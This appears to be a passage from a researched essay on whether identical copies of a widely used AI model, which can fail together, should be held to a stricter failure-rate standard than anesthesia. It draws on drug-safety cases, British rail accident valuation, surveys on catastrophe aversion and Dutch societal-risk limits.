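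The liver breaks halothane down into products that attach to the liver's own proteins, and in a few people the immune system attacks the altered proteins. *Chemical- and Drug-Induced Allergic, Inflammatory, and Autoimmune Diseases Via Haptenation* puts the rate at about 1 in 10,000 repeat exposures in adults. *Impact of General Anesthetics on Postoperative Infections* reports a higher risk for women, older or obese patients, and people taking drugs that speed up certain liver enzymes. These triggers all lie in the individual patient, so one patient's reaction does not make the next patient's more likely, just as with the invented medical model and its rare abbreviation.

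The scattered cases also made the flaw harder to find. A hospital with 5,000 repeat exposures a year would see about one case every two years, and liver failure after surgery can have many other causes. American researchers had to pool records from many hospitals for the National Halothane Study, which appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1966, ten years after the drug was introduced. Newer gases with a lower risk of liver damage, including isoflurane and sevoflurane, eventually remedied the problem.

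Rapacuronium was on the market for a much shorter time. The drug company Organon sold it as Raplon, a fast-acting muscle relaxant that anesthesiologists used when placing breathing tubes. The FDA approved it in August 1999. The Los Angeles Times article *Anesthetic Linked to Five Deaths Is Pulled* (2001) reports that 3.2 percent of 1,956 patients in clinical studies had bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways, compared with 1.8 percent of 713 patients who received other drugs. None of those affected died. The first reported death of a patient with bronchospasm came in February 2000. After five reported deaths, Organon withdrew every batch in March 2001.

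In the letter announcing the withdrawal, Shapse, Organon's medical director, wrote that bronchospasm still seemed to occur as often as the label stated, but that the trials had shown only milder cases and no such deaths. Nobody could calculate an exact rate, because doctors reported cases voluntarily and the company did not know how many patients had received the drug. The cause of each death was uncertain because the patients had also received other drugs.

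*Rapacuronium and Bronchospasm*, an editorial in the journal *Anesthesiology*, discusses 21 cases, 20 of them in children. Fourteen were severe, and in some of these almost no air moved in or out of the lungs. None of the 21 patients had lasting complications, which the editorial credits to the anesthesiologists treating them. Patients with asthma or a respiratory infection seemed to be at greater risk, so here too the trigger lay partly in the patient. The Pharma Letter's *Organon withdraws muscle relaxant in USA on side effect concerns* mentions around 90 other serious cases and reports that pediatric anesthesiologists had meanwhile been warning one another online.

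Neither rapacuronium nor halothane caused a mass event, but each drug's risks were correlated across patients because the true rate of harm was unknown. Anyone who relied on the first labels underestimated the danger to every patient at once. This mistake lasted 19 months for rapacuronium and far longer for halothane.

| Case | Known harm | Reach | Detection | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol contaminated after opening, 1989–2014 | 144 patients, 10 deaths, 20 outbreaks | Patients sharing a vial, syringe or pump | Outbreaks lasted 8 hours to 65 days | One patient per vial, time limits, additives |
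| Propofol batch, 2009 | 41 infections | Everyone who received the batch | Investigators traced cases back to the batch | Recall |
| Durango, 2022–23 | 80 cases, 41 deaths | 1,801 patients at four hospitals | About 6 months | Closure, patient tracing, antifungal drugs |
| Matamoros, 2023 | 24 US cases, 12 deaths | 547 patients at two clinics | About 4 months | Closure, patient tracing, antifungal drugs |
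| Halothane | About 1 in 10,000 repeat exposures | Flaw in every dose, but each trigger affects one patient | First case recognized after 2 years | Gradual replacement by newer gases |
| Rapacuronium | 5 deaths, about 90 other serious cases | Flaw in every dose, but each trigger affects one patient | First reported death after 6 months | Withdrawal after 19 months |

### What kept these events small

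Anesthesia does have correlated failures, as the objection says, and within an outbreak the correlation can be strong. About 4 percent of the 1,801 Durango patients developed meningitis, which by the earlier formula makes r about 0.04, or 40 times the value in the AI example. But in a country that gives 10 million anesthetics a year, pairs among these 1,801 patients make up about one in 31 million of all possible pairs. Nearly all other pairs have a correlation close to zero. If one company runs an AI model on its own servers for all its customers, a single trigger could link most of the pairs.

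People did not treat the outbreaks as part of anesthesia's ordinary risk, either. Mexican authorities closed all four Durango hospitals, and El Universal's *Sentencian por homicidio a dos personas por casos de meningitis en Durango* (2026) reports homicide convictions over four of the deaths. These responses are only weak evidence that people object to correlation itself, because inspectors had also found serious failings at the hospitals. Five deaths were enough to end sales of rapacuronium, but anesthesiologists could use another drug instead.

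Drugs are made in separate batches, and contamination in one batch cannot spread to the next. A centrally served model has no such separation unless the company creates it, for example by releasing an update to a small share of customers first. This helps with flaws that appear during the trial, but a flaw with a rare trigger can go undetected and then reach every customer.

Local handling caused most of the propofol infections and probably the Durango outbreak, but it also limited how many patients were harmed. An anesthetist with poor hygiene can harm only their own patients, who might number in the hundreds or perhaps a couple of thousand if the anesthetist moves between hospitals. AI customers also write their own instructions and choose which documents to supply, so some mistakes affect only one customer. But all customers share the model's weights and the AI company's own settings,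 so a mistake there can affect them all.

Having a replacement drug makes it easier to stop using a bad one. The rapacuronium editorial recommends rocuronium, which works almost as fast but lasts a little longer, so the anesthetist might have to wait another 10 to 20 minutes after a very short operation. AI customers have some of the same protection because they can switch to a rival company's model, but switching may be harder. A hospital can keep both relaxants in the same cabinet, and its staff already know how to use them. A business that has built its work around one model may need weeks to move, and the rival model may make some of the same errors.

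Clinicians at the bedside probably saved most of the children who reacted to rapacuronium. But they can only respond to harm that appears while they are still there, so they could not protect the women in Durango, whose harm appeared later. AI models often work with nobody watching each task, and as noted earlier, a second copy of a model is poor at catching the first one's mistakes.

Anesthesia also reaches people more slowly than a widely used AI model does. The Durango hospitals took months to give 1,801 spinal and epidural anesthetics, while a model with 10 million uses a year reaches that number in about an hour and a half. If a fault in such a model went unnoticed for six months, as the fungus did, it could affect 5 million uses. At Durango's rate of 80 cases among 1,801 patients, about 220,000 of those uses would fail. A company would probably notice a fault that common within hours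 if the damage were visible at once, but it might not if the damage took weeks to appear and showed up somewhere else, as it did in Durango. However, a company that keeps good records could contact the affected customers and stop every copy at once, whereas US officials never reached 63 of the 233 people on their Matamoros list.

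## The view that correlation leaves the acceptable rate unchanged

One can accept that copies of an AI model may fail together on a scale never seen in anesthesia and still hold AI and anesthesia to the same per-use failure rate. People who take this view judge a system by how much harm it does on average and whether the alternative does more. Correlation affects neither, because it doesn't change the expected number of failures.

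Correlation doesn't change any user's personal risk either, just as it doesn't change a patient's. Someone who dies in a disaster loses as much as someone who dies alone. Fleurbaey (2010) notes in *Assessing risky social situations* that the sum of individuals' expected well-being equals the expected value of their total well-being. A regulator who adds up every person's risk will therefore get the same total as one who adds up the harm from every possible disaster, weighted by its probability.

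Suppose a regulator must choose between two models. One fails in 1 use out of 100,000, with strongly correlated failures, and the other fails in 1.1 uses out of 100,000, with independent failures. Every user who cares only about their own safety would pick the first. A regulator who gives extra weight to large accidents might pick the second, which means a higher risk for every user and ten more failures a year on average. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a review of the theory and evidence, point out that rules of this kind violate the Pareto principle, under which a planner should choose an option that everyone prefers.

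People sometimes even have reason to want a common fate. Rheinberger and Treich quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A family of four must fly, and one of four aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is three in four however they travel. If they take separate planes, one of them will certainly die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, they will probably all live, and if they don't, none of them will be left to grieve.

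### The price of a stricter rule

British railways once paid more to prevent deaths in large accidents and then stopped. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) describes how British Rail decided in 1994 to spend up to £2 million to prevent one expected death where an accident could affect many people who had little control over the risk. That was 2.8 times the figure for road deaths, which British Rail used for accidents such as falls from platforms. RSSB, the industry's safety body, dropped the higher figure in 2003. It now calculates the benefit of a safety measure by multiplying the expected reduction in risk by a single value for each death prevented.

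In *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (2017), Jack, writing as RSSB's policy director, reports that research found "no logical reasons" to raise this value because of public anxiety about disasters. In *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2022), the rail regulator, ORR, similarly tells inspectors that operators need not consider the political reaction to accidents with many deaths, which is a matter for government and regulators.

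The economist Andrew Evans has defended this position for decades. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, reject societal risk limits and recommend minimizing "average harm" instead. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate one objection to such limits with an example of two systems. Each system barely meets the limit on its own, but when a regulator assesses them together against a doubled limit, they meet it with almost half to spare.

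Ignoring averages can mean preventing far fewer deaths with the same money. In 2008, after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, the US Congress ordered railroads to install automatic braking across the network. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, reports that the government expected the system to cost $13.2 billion over 20 years and bring $674 million in safety benefits. The government valued each death prevented at $6 million. Measures that just broke even at that value would have prevented about 2,200 deaths for the same money. The braking system's benefits to people, including injuries prevented, were equivalent to preventing about 80 deaths. Congress may have cared less about the size of such accidents than about their being preventable, which Evans describes as a powerful argument in itself when the victims are blameless passengers.

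Expensive rail safety rules could also cause deaths by raising fares and pushing passengers into cars, which are riskier. Evans and a colleague tested this for a similar braking system in Britain and found that the change in overall safety would be small. The main loss on the railways is therefore the other safety measures that the money could have paid for.

Delay does more direct damage when a new system would replace something more dangerous. RAND, an American research institute, has argued that driverless cars should be allowed on the road once they are safer than human drivers, because people go on dying in ordinary cars while everyone waits for better ones. If human drivers kill 30,000 people a year in some country and driverless cars would kill 10 percent fewer, each year of waiting leads to 3,000 more deaths on average. That average is the same even if all the driverless cars run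 the same software and some of the deaths they cause come in clusters.

In the running example, suppose people now do the model's work and fail twice as often, in 200 of the 10 million uses a year. Each year without the model then results in 100 additional failures. If a regulator holds the model back for three years until its failure rate falls to a tenth of its current level, there are 300 additional failures, and the better model needs a little over three years of use to make up for them. If the developer could have improved the model just as quickly while people were using it, the delay has no benefit.

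Even perfect correlation makes no difference on this view. Over 100,000 years, the model would on average fail 10 million times, all in a single event, and people would fail 20 million times, one case at a time.

On this view, a failure rate that is good enough for anesthesia is good enough for the model when the harm per failure, the benefit per use and the alternatives are similar. This does not make 1 in 100,000 acceptable for every task. A patient accepts a small risk of death to have an operation, but nobody would accept that risk to have an email edited.

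### What surveys find

The British railways based their policy partly on what passengers wanted. Jones-Lee and Spackman describe a 1994 study for the London Underground in which 222 people discussed safety in small groups. Sixty-seven percent disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 20 percent agreed. Researchers then asked them to compare two safety programs that would cost the same and prevent the same number of deaths. Forty-six percent preferred the program against small accidents, 23 percent preferred the one against large accidents, and 31 percent thought them equally good. Some participants doubted that money could prevent large accidents, whose causes are hard to predict, so the answers partly reflect beliefs about what prevents accidents.

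Opinion changed little after a rail disaster. In 1998, 20 percent of 130 participants thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. The next year, a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people. In a follow-up study of 150 people, 23 percent thought so.

In the largest British survey, conducted in 2006, nearly 3,000 people compared ways of preventing deaths. Their answers implied a small premium for large accidents, with a death in a major collision counting 1.18 times as much as a passenger's death in a single-fatality accident. Jack nevertheless describes the research as finding a value "no higher" for large accidents.

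Researchers also dispute how to average the answers. In *Biased statistic leads to less spending for severe railway accidents* (2014), the engineer Philip Thomas argues that the index behind the 2003 decision gave too little weight to people who wanted more spent on large accidents. Jones-Lee and Spackman appear to prefer this index, which limits the effect of extreme answers. If one person values both kinds of death equally and another thinks deaths in large accidents are ten times as bad, their ratios average 5.5, but the index gives about 1.8. Jones-Lee and Spackman reply, in effect, that plain averages of ratios are misleading. If half a group thinks A is twice as important as B and the other half thinks the reverse, the average ratio favors whichever comes first in the ratio by 1.25 to 1. The choice hardly matters for the Underground study, where the plain average (0.98) and the index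 (0.79) were both below 1. It could matter more for the 2006 survey, where the index was already above 1.

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results on catastrophe aversion, which they define as preferring the less spread-out of two distributions of deaths with the same average. Of these, 13 point to the opposite preference, three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. The count makes the evidence look more decisive than it is, because it includes the Underground study as a case where 67 percent thought separate accidents worse, although some of those people may have thought them as bad as a single large one.

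Wording also strongly affects people's choices. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between a program with a certain outcome for 600 patients and a gamble that had the same average outcome but risked losing everyone. When the options described lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain outcome, compared with 22 percent when they described deaths. In a later version that mentioned both, 43 percent chose the certain outcome.

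The type of hazard may matter too. People were averse to catastrophe when considering nuclear accidents but not road accidents, and 22 senior French officials responsible for public safety showed the same pattern. AI failures may seem more like nuclear accidents, since they are unfamiliar and the victims have little control. Most of the studies also asked about fewer than 1,000 lives, far fewer than the number of people a widely used model reaches.

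### Equal risks make large accidents likelier

A regulator who wants to avoid large accidents may also have to give up some fairness. Rheinberger and Treich explain Keeney's 1980 result that, when people's risks are independent and the expected number of deaths is fixed, making the risks more equal makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic.

When one death is expected between two people, the risks are most unequal if one person is certain to die and the other is safe, in which case exactly one dies. If each instead has an independent one in two chance of dying, the risks are equal, but there is a one in four chance that both die. For larger groups with independent risks, the variance of the death toll is the sum of p(1 − p) over everyone at risk, where p is each person's chance of dying. For a given average p, this variance is greatest when everyone has the same p.

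People's reactions to this conflict vary. In one study, 100 of 118 participants approved of sacrificing one person to save 99 others, rather than letting all 100 run a 1 in 100 risk. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 participants preferred the shared risk. They also asked how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. All but one of the 53 wanted equal doses, which gave everyone a 10 percent risk of death. The alternative was to give half the islanders larger doses, leaving them with a 5 percent risk and the others with 15 percent. Rheinberger and Treich count the choice of equal doses as acceptance of catastrophe, but equal doses raise the standard deviation of the number of deaths only from 2.96 to 3, so the participants were almost certainly choosing fairness.

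Keeney's result supports a single standard less than it first seems to. Correlation widens the spread in total failures, so a developer who stops copies from failing together narrows that spread and leaves every user's risk equal. The conflict returns if the developer instead divides users among different models. Giving half of them a model that fails in 0.5 uses per 100,000 and the other half one that fails in 1.5 would limit how many users any single flaw could affect, but it would make some users three times as likely to suffer a failure as others.

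### What the view takes for granted

The argument assumes that harms add up, so that 1,000 deaths together are 1,000 times as bad as one. Rheinberger and Treich describe a common way to relax this assumption, which scores an accident with d deaths as d raised to a power γ. Harms add up if γ is 1, but a study of road accidents estimated γ at 0.84, which makes one accident with 100 deaths about as bad as 48 accidents with one death each.

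At the scale of the running example, small changes in γ have large effects. If all 10 million uses fail together, a γ of 1.2 makes that event 25 times as bad as 10 million separate failures, and the acceptable rate would have to fall from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2.5 million. A γ of 0.84 would make it about one-thirteenth as bad. The road study's estimate is weak evidence about failures that affect millions of people, because the accidents it covered killed only a handful.

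Failures that happen together can also do more harm than the same failures happening separately because, as in anesthesia, rescuers cannot help everyone at once. A failure that would have been harmless alone may become fatal in a shared event.

The argument also depends on someone knowing the failure rate. Suppose the developer is 99 percent sure that the rate is 1 in 100,000, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The expected number of failures is then 199 a year, which wipes out the model's advantage over human workers. Expected harm is still the right thing to calculate, but about half of it now comes from that 1 percent chance, which is very hard to estimate. At the higher rate, steady failures would come to about 27 a day and the developer could withdraw the model early, but a single shared event might give no such warning.

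British rail guidance from ORR allows operators to give extra weight to the consequences of rare failures whose likelihood is very uncertain. Jack explains that collisions are hard to estimate because they are rare and similar ones can have very different results, such as the seven deaths at Southall and the 31 at Ladbroke Grove. So a regulator could give large accidents no extra weight for their size and still require a lower estimated failure rate from an AI model because the estimate is poor.

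Finally, averaging over many years makes sense only if society survives the worst year. Rheinberger and Treich cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares 200 certain deaths with a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths. Both average 200 deaths, but Sunstein thinks the second is much worse, because losing two thirds of the US population would do far more than a million times the damage of losing 200 people. If that is right, a low average rate cannot by itself justify using a model whose failure could do such damage.

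Trouble can begin well short of that. If each failure in the running example cost $1 million in compensation, independent failures would cost the company about $100 million in an ordinary year, an amount it could insure. Ten million failures at once would cost $10 trillion, which no company could pay. Rheinberger and Treich note that limited liability weakens a firm's incentive to prevent accidents whose costs exceed what it can pay, and that extreme events may also destroy the courts and insurers that normally deal with the aftermath.

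Jack similarly limits the rail industry's position, distinguishing railway accidents, which mostly harm people on or near the trains, from nuclear accidents, which can harm a large part of the surrounding population. The railway reasoning fits the software update that produces 50,000 wrong medical summaries in a morning, provided doctors can correct most of them, but it was never meant to cover a failure that reaches most of a country's hospitals at once.

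## The view that shared failures need a separate, stricter limit

Someone can accept the argument from averages and still want a separate limit on shared failures. That argument is based on the number of failures, but a failure that happens alongside thousands of others may do more damage than the same failure on its own. There may be too few rescuers, nobody able to compensate the victims, or no working service to switch to. Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors already treat failures with a shared cause separately, though critics have attacked one common way of doing this since the 1990s.

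### Too few rescuers

Suppose every failure is fatal unless rescuers treat the person. They can treat up to 10 people a day and save three in four of those they treat. If 100 failures occur over a year, one every few days, the rescuers treat everyone and an average of 25 people die. If all 100 occur on the same day, the rescuers treat 10 people and save an average of 7.5, so 92.5 die. The per-use failure rate is the same in both cases, but expected deaths are 3.7 times as high in the second.

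People who judge a system only by expected harm can accept this, since it only corrects their calculation. In this example, correlation can at most quadruple the deaths, because the worst case is that the rescuers save nobody. A regulator who accepts a rate of 1 in 100,000 for scattered failures would therefore have to require 1 in 400,000 if all failures were shared, but nothing stricter.

The better rescue normally works, the more deaths can increase when it fails. If rescuers normally save 99 people in 100, losing the rescuers can multiply deaths by 100. In the British cardiac arrest project, potentially serious complications were about 170 times as common as arrests, though rescue accounts for only part of that difference.

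The number of failures per rescuer is what matters, and even a huge shared event may barely raise it. In the earlier example, 50,000 clinics each get one wrong summary on the same morning. Because each clinic has only one error to catch, a doctor or pharmacist who usually spots a wrong dose can still do so. The shared failure becomes a problem if the errors get past them and thousands of patients need intensive care, because those patients must share a limited number of hospital beds.

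Dutch rules for plants that handle hazardous substances treat rescue separately from the probability of an accident. Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), a government decree, required authorities to state in each permit decision how responders could contain a disaster and how people nearby could reach safety. Authorities also had to let the regional fire service advise them. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a factsheet on the law that has since replaced these rules, describes medical care for victims as an entirely new factor in permit decisions. At the time, the ministry and the medical services were still discussing how to assess it.

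### Losses that nobody can make good

Shared failures differ from scattered ones because they can leave people with less to recover with. When one hospital loses its patient records, other hospitals can take in its patients and send copies of old letters and test results. Those copies would be gone too if every hospital in the country lost its records in the same week. Irreversibility alone is no reason to treat the two kinds of failure differently, because a single death is as irreversible as a death in a disaster.

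Compensation also depends on most people being unharmed. No company could pay for 10 million failures at once, and insurance does not solve this. If premiums match the average cost, an insurer would have to collect them for 100,000 years to pay for an event that happens once in 100,000 years, and the event could happen in the third year.

Victims of separate failures may go uncompensated too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, calls it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with harm from AI. Such harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is divided among the model's developer, the companies that build applications on it, the organizations that deploy them and the users. A shared event might be easier to trace, since thousands of identical errors suggest a single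 cause, but the company responsible may be bankrupt by the time a court finds it liable.

This argument supports keeping some events rare but doesn't establish how rare they should be. It also suggests a threshold, since a country can lose 10 or 1,000 people and still look after the survivors, and recovery becomes doubtful only above some much larger number. That would justify a special limit for very large events, but hardly a rule that treats 100 deaths in one event as much worse than 100 separate deaths.

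### Backups that run on the same model

Switching to another service when one fails helps only if the other still works. According to Bengio and colleagues, a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields that together affect billions of users. They call this a source of "single points of failure", because a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, across several sectors at once. Even models from different companies may share weaknesses. Fixing a model already in use is also hard, because the repair disrupts work that relies on the model.

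*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) traces this concentration to cost. Only well-funded companies can train the most capable models, so many AI agents will probably run on a few similar ones and share their biases and security holes. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British finance, points out that a firm cannot see or remove such a shared dependency on its own. For example, a bank might sign with a second supplier as a precaution without learning that both suppliers use the same model.

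Suppose a hospital's main system for sorting emergency patients and its backup are each down on 1 day in 1,000. If the outages are independent, both systems are down on the same day about once every 2,700 years. If both run on the same model and every outage comes from that model, this happens about once every 2.7 years.

Few backups are at either extreme. Nuclear engineers have worked with the cases in between since the 1970s, often by means of the *beta-factor model*. It divides a component's probability of failure, Q, into two parts. A share β of its failures come from causes that disable all similar components at once, such as a design error, a flood in the pump room or the same maintenance mistake on every pump. The remaining failures are independent. If a reactor has two pumps and needs only one, the chance that both fail is about

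[(1 − β)Q]² + βQ

The table applies the model to components that each fail 1 time in 1,000.

| Components, of which one must work | β = 0 (independent) | β = 0.1 | β = 1 (always fail together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With β at 0.1, a second pump makes the plant about ten times safer, and a third adds almost no further safety. Engineers can use β to set a limit on failures that share a cause. If both pumps may fail together at most 1 time in 100,000, β must be below about 0.009. Engineers often assume values between 0.01 and 0.1 for similar equipment, so the plant would probably need a second pump of a different design, in a different room, with a different maintenance crew.

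The same arithmetic applies to safeguards on an AI model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers stacking safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.01. If the failures are independent and harm requires every technique to fail, five techniques bring the risk down to 1 in 10 billion. With β at 0.1, the same five fail together about 1 time in 1,000, which is ten million times as often. A developer who assumed independence would not discover this by testing each technique alone.

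### Splitting the failure rate in two

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component. That is a fair simplification for two or three pumps, but an event that affects a widely used AI model may hit only a fraction of its uses. The size of the event then needs its own place in the calculation:

per-use failure rate = independent part + (shared events per year × uses that fail per event) ÷ uses per year

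Two hypothetical models are each used 10 million times a year, and every failure kills one person. The first has only independent failures, at a rate of 1 in 100,000, so it causes about 100 deaths a year. The second fails only when a shared event makes 100,000 uses fail, which happens once in 1,000 years on average. Its average failure rate is also 1 in 100,000 (0.001 × 100,000 ÷ 10 million), but it would cause no deaths in about nine centuries out of ten.

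A limit on the total failure rate cannot distinguish between these models. With two limits, a regulator could compare the independent part with anesthesia and hold the shared part to a different standard, if anyone can estimate the shared part. Knowing β, the fraction of failures that are shared, would not be enough, because it doesn't determine how large or how frequent the shared events are. If a tenth of the failures in a model with the same overall rate are shared, shared events cause 10 deaths a year on average, which could mean 10 deaths every year or 100,000 deaths once in 10,000 years.

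### The Dutch limit for hazardous plants

A *societal risk limit* is a ceiling on how often accidents that kill N or more people may happen, and it gets stricter as N grows. Engineers draw it as a line, called an FN-line, on a graph of frequency (F) against number of deaths (N). The Dutch line for a plant with hazardous substances is 0.001/N² accidents a year. Gedeputeerde Staten van Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023), a South Holland provincial policy rule that took effect in January 2024, gives three points on this line. An accident with 10 or more deaths should happen at most once in 100,000 years, one with 100 or more at most once in 10 million years, and one with 1,000 or more at most once in a billion years. The province says the ultimate purpose is to prevent social disruption.

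An accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely, so the average number of deaths the line allows falls as accidents get larger. A plant whose only possible accident kills 10 people is allowed an average of one death every 10,000 years. If that accident would kill 1,000 people, the plant is allowed an average of one death every million years.

The 2004 decree set a separate limit to protect individuals. A new plant could not expose someone who stayed permanently at a nearby home or school to more than a one in a million chance of death a year. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues explain in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that this was not enough, because an accident can reach far beyond the area where any one person's risk is high. Everyone in a town may be quite safe individually, but a single explosion could still kill hundreds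 of them. Users of a widely used model with a low failure rate per use are in a similar position.

For an accident that kills 100,000 people, the formula allows a frequency of 10⁻¹³ a year, or once in 10 trillion years. An accident of that size once every 1,000 years would be 10 billion times the limit. The 100 scattered deaths a year would not count against the limit, because the Dutch rule ignores accidents with fewer than 10 deaths.

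### Why the limit may not fit a worldwide service

These numbers are also a reason to doubt the comparison. South Holland's line stops at 1,000 deaths, and no company could show that a disaster will happen less than once in 10 trillion years. Jonkman and colleagues report that even for chemical plants, calculated risks varied by orders of magnitude with the analyst's judgment and the model used, until the government prescribed a single method. If the formula is extended down to accidents with one death, it allows one death in 1,000 years, and the model with scattered failures causes 100,000 times that rate. A service with 10 million uses a year would fail such a test almost regardless of how its failures are grouped.

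The line applies to one plant at a time. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, shows how it could apply to a whole country. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defenses proposed that, nationally, the expected number of deaths a year plus three standard deviations must stay below 100 times a "policy factor". This factor is higher for risks that people choose and benefit from than for those imposed on them. It is 1 for driving, 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for a nearby factory.

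Suppose 1,000 independent plants each have a small chance f per year of an accident that kills N people. The variance of the yearly death total is about 1,000 × f × N². If the policy factor is 0.03, three standard deviations must stay below 3 deaths, so f must stay below 0.001/N², which is the Dutch line. N is squared because the rule caps the standard deviation, and the 0.001 comes from sharing a national allowance among 1,000 plants. This derivation is a reconstruction, since Jonkman and colleagues report that the government first developed the line for filling stations selling liquefied petroleum gas and later extended it to large chemical plants.

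A single worldwide service is one installation instead of 1,000, and it serves about 470 times the population of the Netherlands. It seems fairer to apply the national test to it directly, with an allowance proportional to population.

| | Expected deaths a year | Standard deviation | Expected deaths plus three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scattered deaths a year | 100 | 10 | 130 |
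| 100,000 deaths once in 1,000 years | 100 | about 3,200 | about 9,600 |

With the factor of 0.03 that fits chemical plants, the worldwide allowance is about 1,400. The scattered deaths pass easily, and the shared event fails by a factor of about seven instead of 10 billion. With a factor of 1, as for driving, the allowance is about 47,000 and both pass. The shared event starts to pass at a factor of about 0.2, which is between the factors for flooding and driving. Whether it passes therefore depends largely on whether the victims are users who chose the service for its benefits or bystanders, for whom the Dutch rule was written.

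Scaling the allowance by population is debatable. A disaster confined to one country would use up an allowance meant for the whole world, and that country's rescuers and institutions would have to cope with it.

In another respect, the Dutch line is too lenient for AI, because its derivation assumes that plants fail independently. If 1,000 plants all ran on the same AI model and always failed together, the standard deviation of the national death toll would be about 32 times as large, and each plant's limit would have to be 1,000 times stricter to meet the same national test. The textbook makes a mistake on this point in a worked example, where it lists a standard deviation of 0.1 deaths for an accident that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 people. That figure would be right for 100 independent risks, but the standard deviation is 1 death when all 100 people die together.

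Jonkman and colleagues faced the same problem with floods. They first estimated the national risk by adding up the risks of separate areas, each with its own ring of dikes, as if no two could flood at once. But in the 1953 flood, dikes broke in about 140 places, across roughly 10 of today's areas. They found that simultaneous flooding could have a significant effect on the national risk.

It is also unclear what would count as one plant in the case of AI. South Holland's limit for roads, railways and waterways applies per kilometer and is ten times as lenient as its limit for plants, so a 50-kilometer route is allowed 500 times as many accidents of a given size as a plant. A regulator of AI could set the limit per model, per company or per customer. A per-customer limit would give a model with 1,000 customers 1,000 allowances, although one flaw could harm all the customers at once.

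### Inconsistent verdicts

Evans and Verlander's criticism centers on the choice of unit. They argue that limits of this kind are incoherent because the verdict on the same risks can depend on how someone presents them. Of the two systems mentioned earlier, one has an accident that kills 10 people every 10 years, and the other has one that kills 100 people every 100 years. Each causes one death a year on average and exactly meets a limit of 1/N accidents a year with N or more deaths. If the two are judged together, the limit becomes 2/N. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, against 0.2 allowed, and 0.01 with 100 or more, against 0.02 allowed. An owner who submitted one assessment for both could let each become 80 percent more dangerous and still pass.

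Evans and Verlander also object that the test depends only on the point where a system comes closest to the line or goes furthest over it, not on the rest of the distribution. Høj gives an example in *F-N Criterion lines*. One system has a single type of accident and just touches the line. Another has accidents of every size from 1 to 1,000 deaths and touches the line all the way along. Both are just acceptable, but the second causes 7.5 times as many deaths on average.

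Høj shows that under the squared line, each death in a 100-death accident counts as 100 times as bad as a death on its own. At 7 million Swiss francs per single death, the accident costs almost 70 billion francs more than 100 separate deaths. By the same reasoning, 100,000 deaths in one event are as bad as 10 billion separate deaths, more than the number of people alive. The shortage of rescuers in the earlier example can justify a weight of 4, but it is hard to see how the other two arguments could justify the rest for every event of that size.

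Jonkman and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to link these limits to expected utility, but they argue that the limits have proved to be practical tools. They justify the square by public aversion to large accidents, citing a study in which people worried more about rare, severe floods than the average damage would warrant. The British surveys of rail passengers found little such aversion, so this is a weak general defense of the square.

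A better reply is that Dutch authorities treat the line as a reference value rather than a strict limit. They may approve a plant that exceeds it if they can justify the decision, and they must also justify an increase in risk below it. An inconsistent test does less damage when authorities use it only to start a discussion. South Holland adds that the calculation shows which accident scenarios contribute most to the risk and which measures would reduce it.

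The national government was less satisfied. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local officials, reports that an evaluation found that the concepts and the curve did not match how administrators and citizens think about risk. Discussion of safety measures also came too late in planning. The new law no longer prescribes the curve, although authorities must still consider the chance of an accident with 10 or more deaths. Planners instead begin with maps of where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The equivalent for an AI model would be to begin by identifying which uses a single event could affect, and how many.

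Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents and adding them to the average harm that Evans and Verlander would minimize. The concerns behind all three arguments for a separate limit could be counted as extra harm in this calculation. People still disagree about what to do when nobody can confidently estimate that harm or how often the events happen. Even then, a company can count how many uses depend on one model or one update.

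Suppose the company in the example replaces its model with ten unrelated ones, each serving a tenth of the users and each failing for all of its users at once as often as the old one did. Shared events become ten times as frequent and a tenth as large, so the average number of deaths stays at 100 a year. Someone who only adds up deaths would see no gain and might object to the cost of ten models. Under the squared line, however, the service is ten times closer to acceptable. Fewer people also die if rescuers can handle 10,000 failures at once but not 100,000.

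## The view that identical copies are easier to make safe

Some people think identical copies are easier to make safe than separate systems or separate people. Heavy use reveals rare flaws early, and a single repair then removes each flaw from every copy, whereas anesthetists have to be retrained one by one. Ten unrelated models would have ten sets of flaws, and each model would get only a tenth of the use that reveals them.

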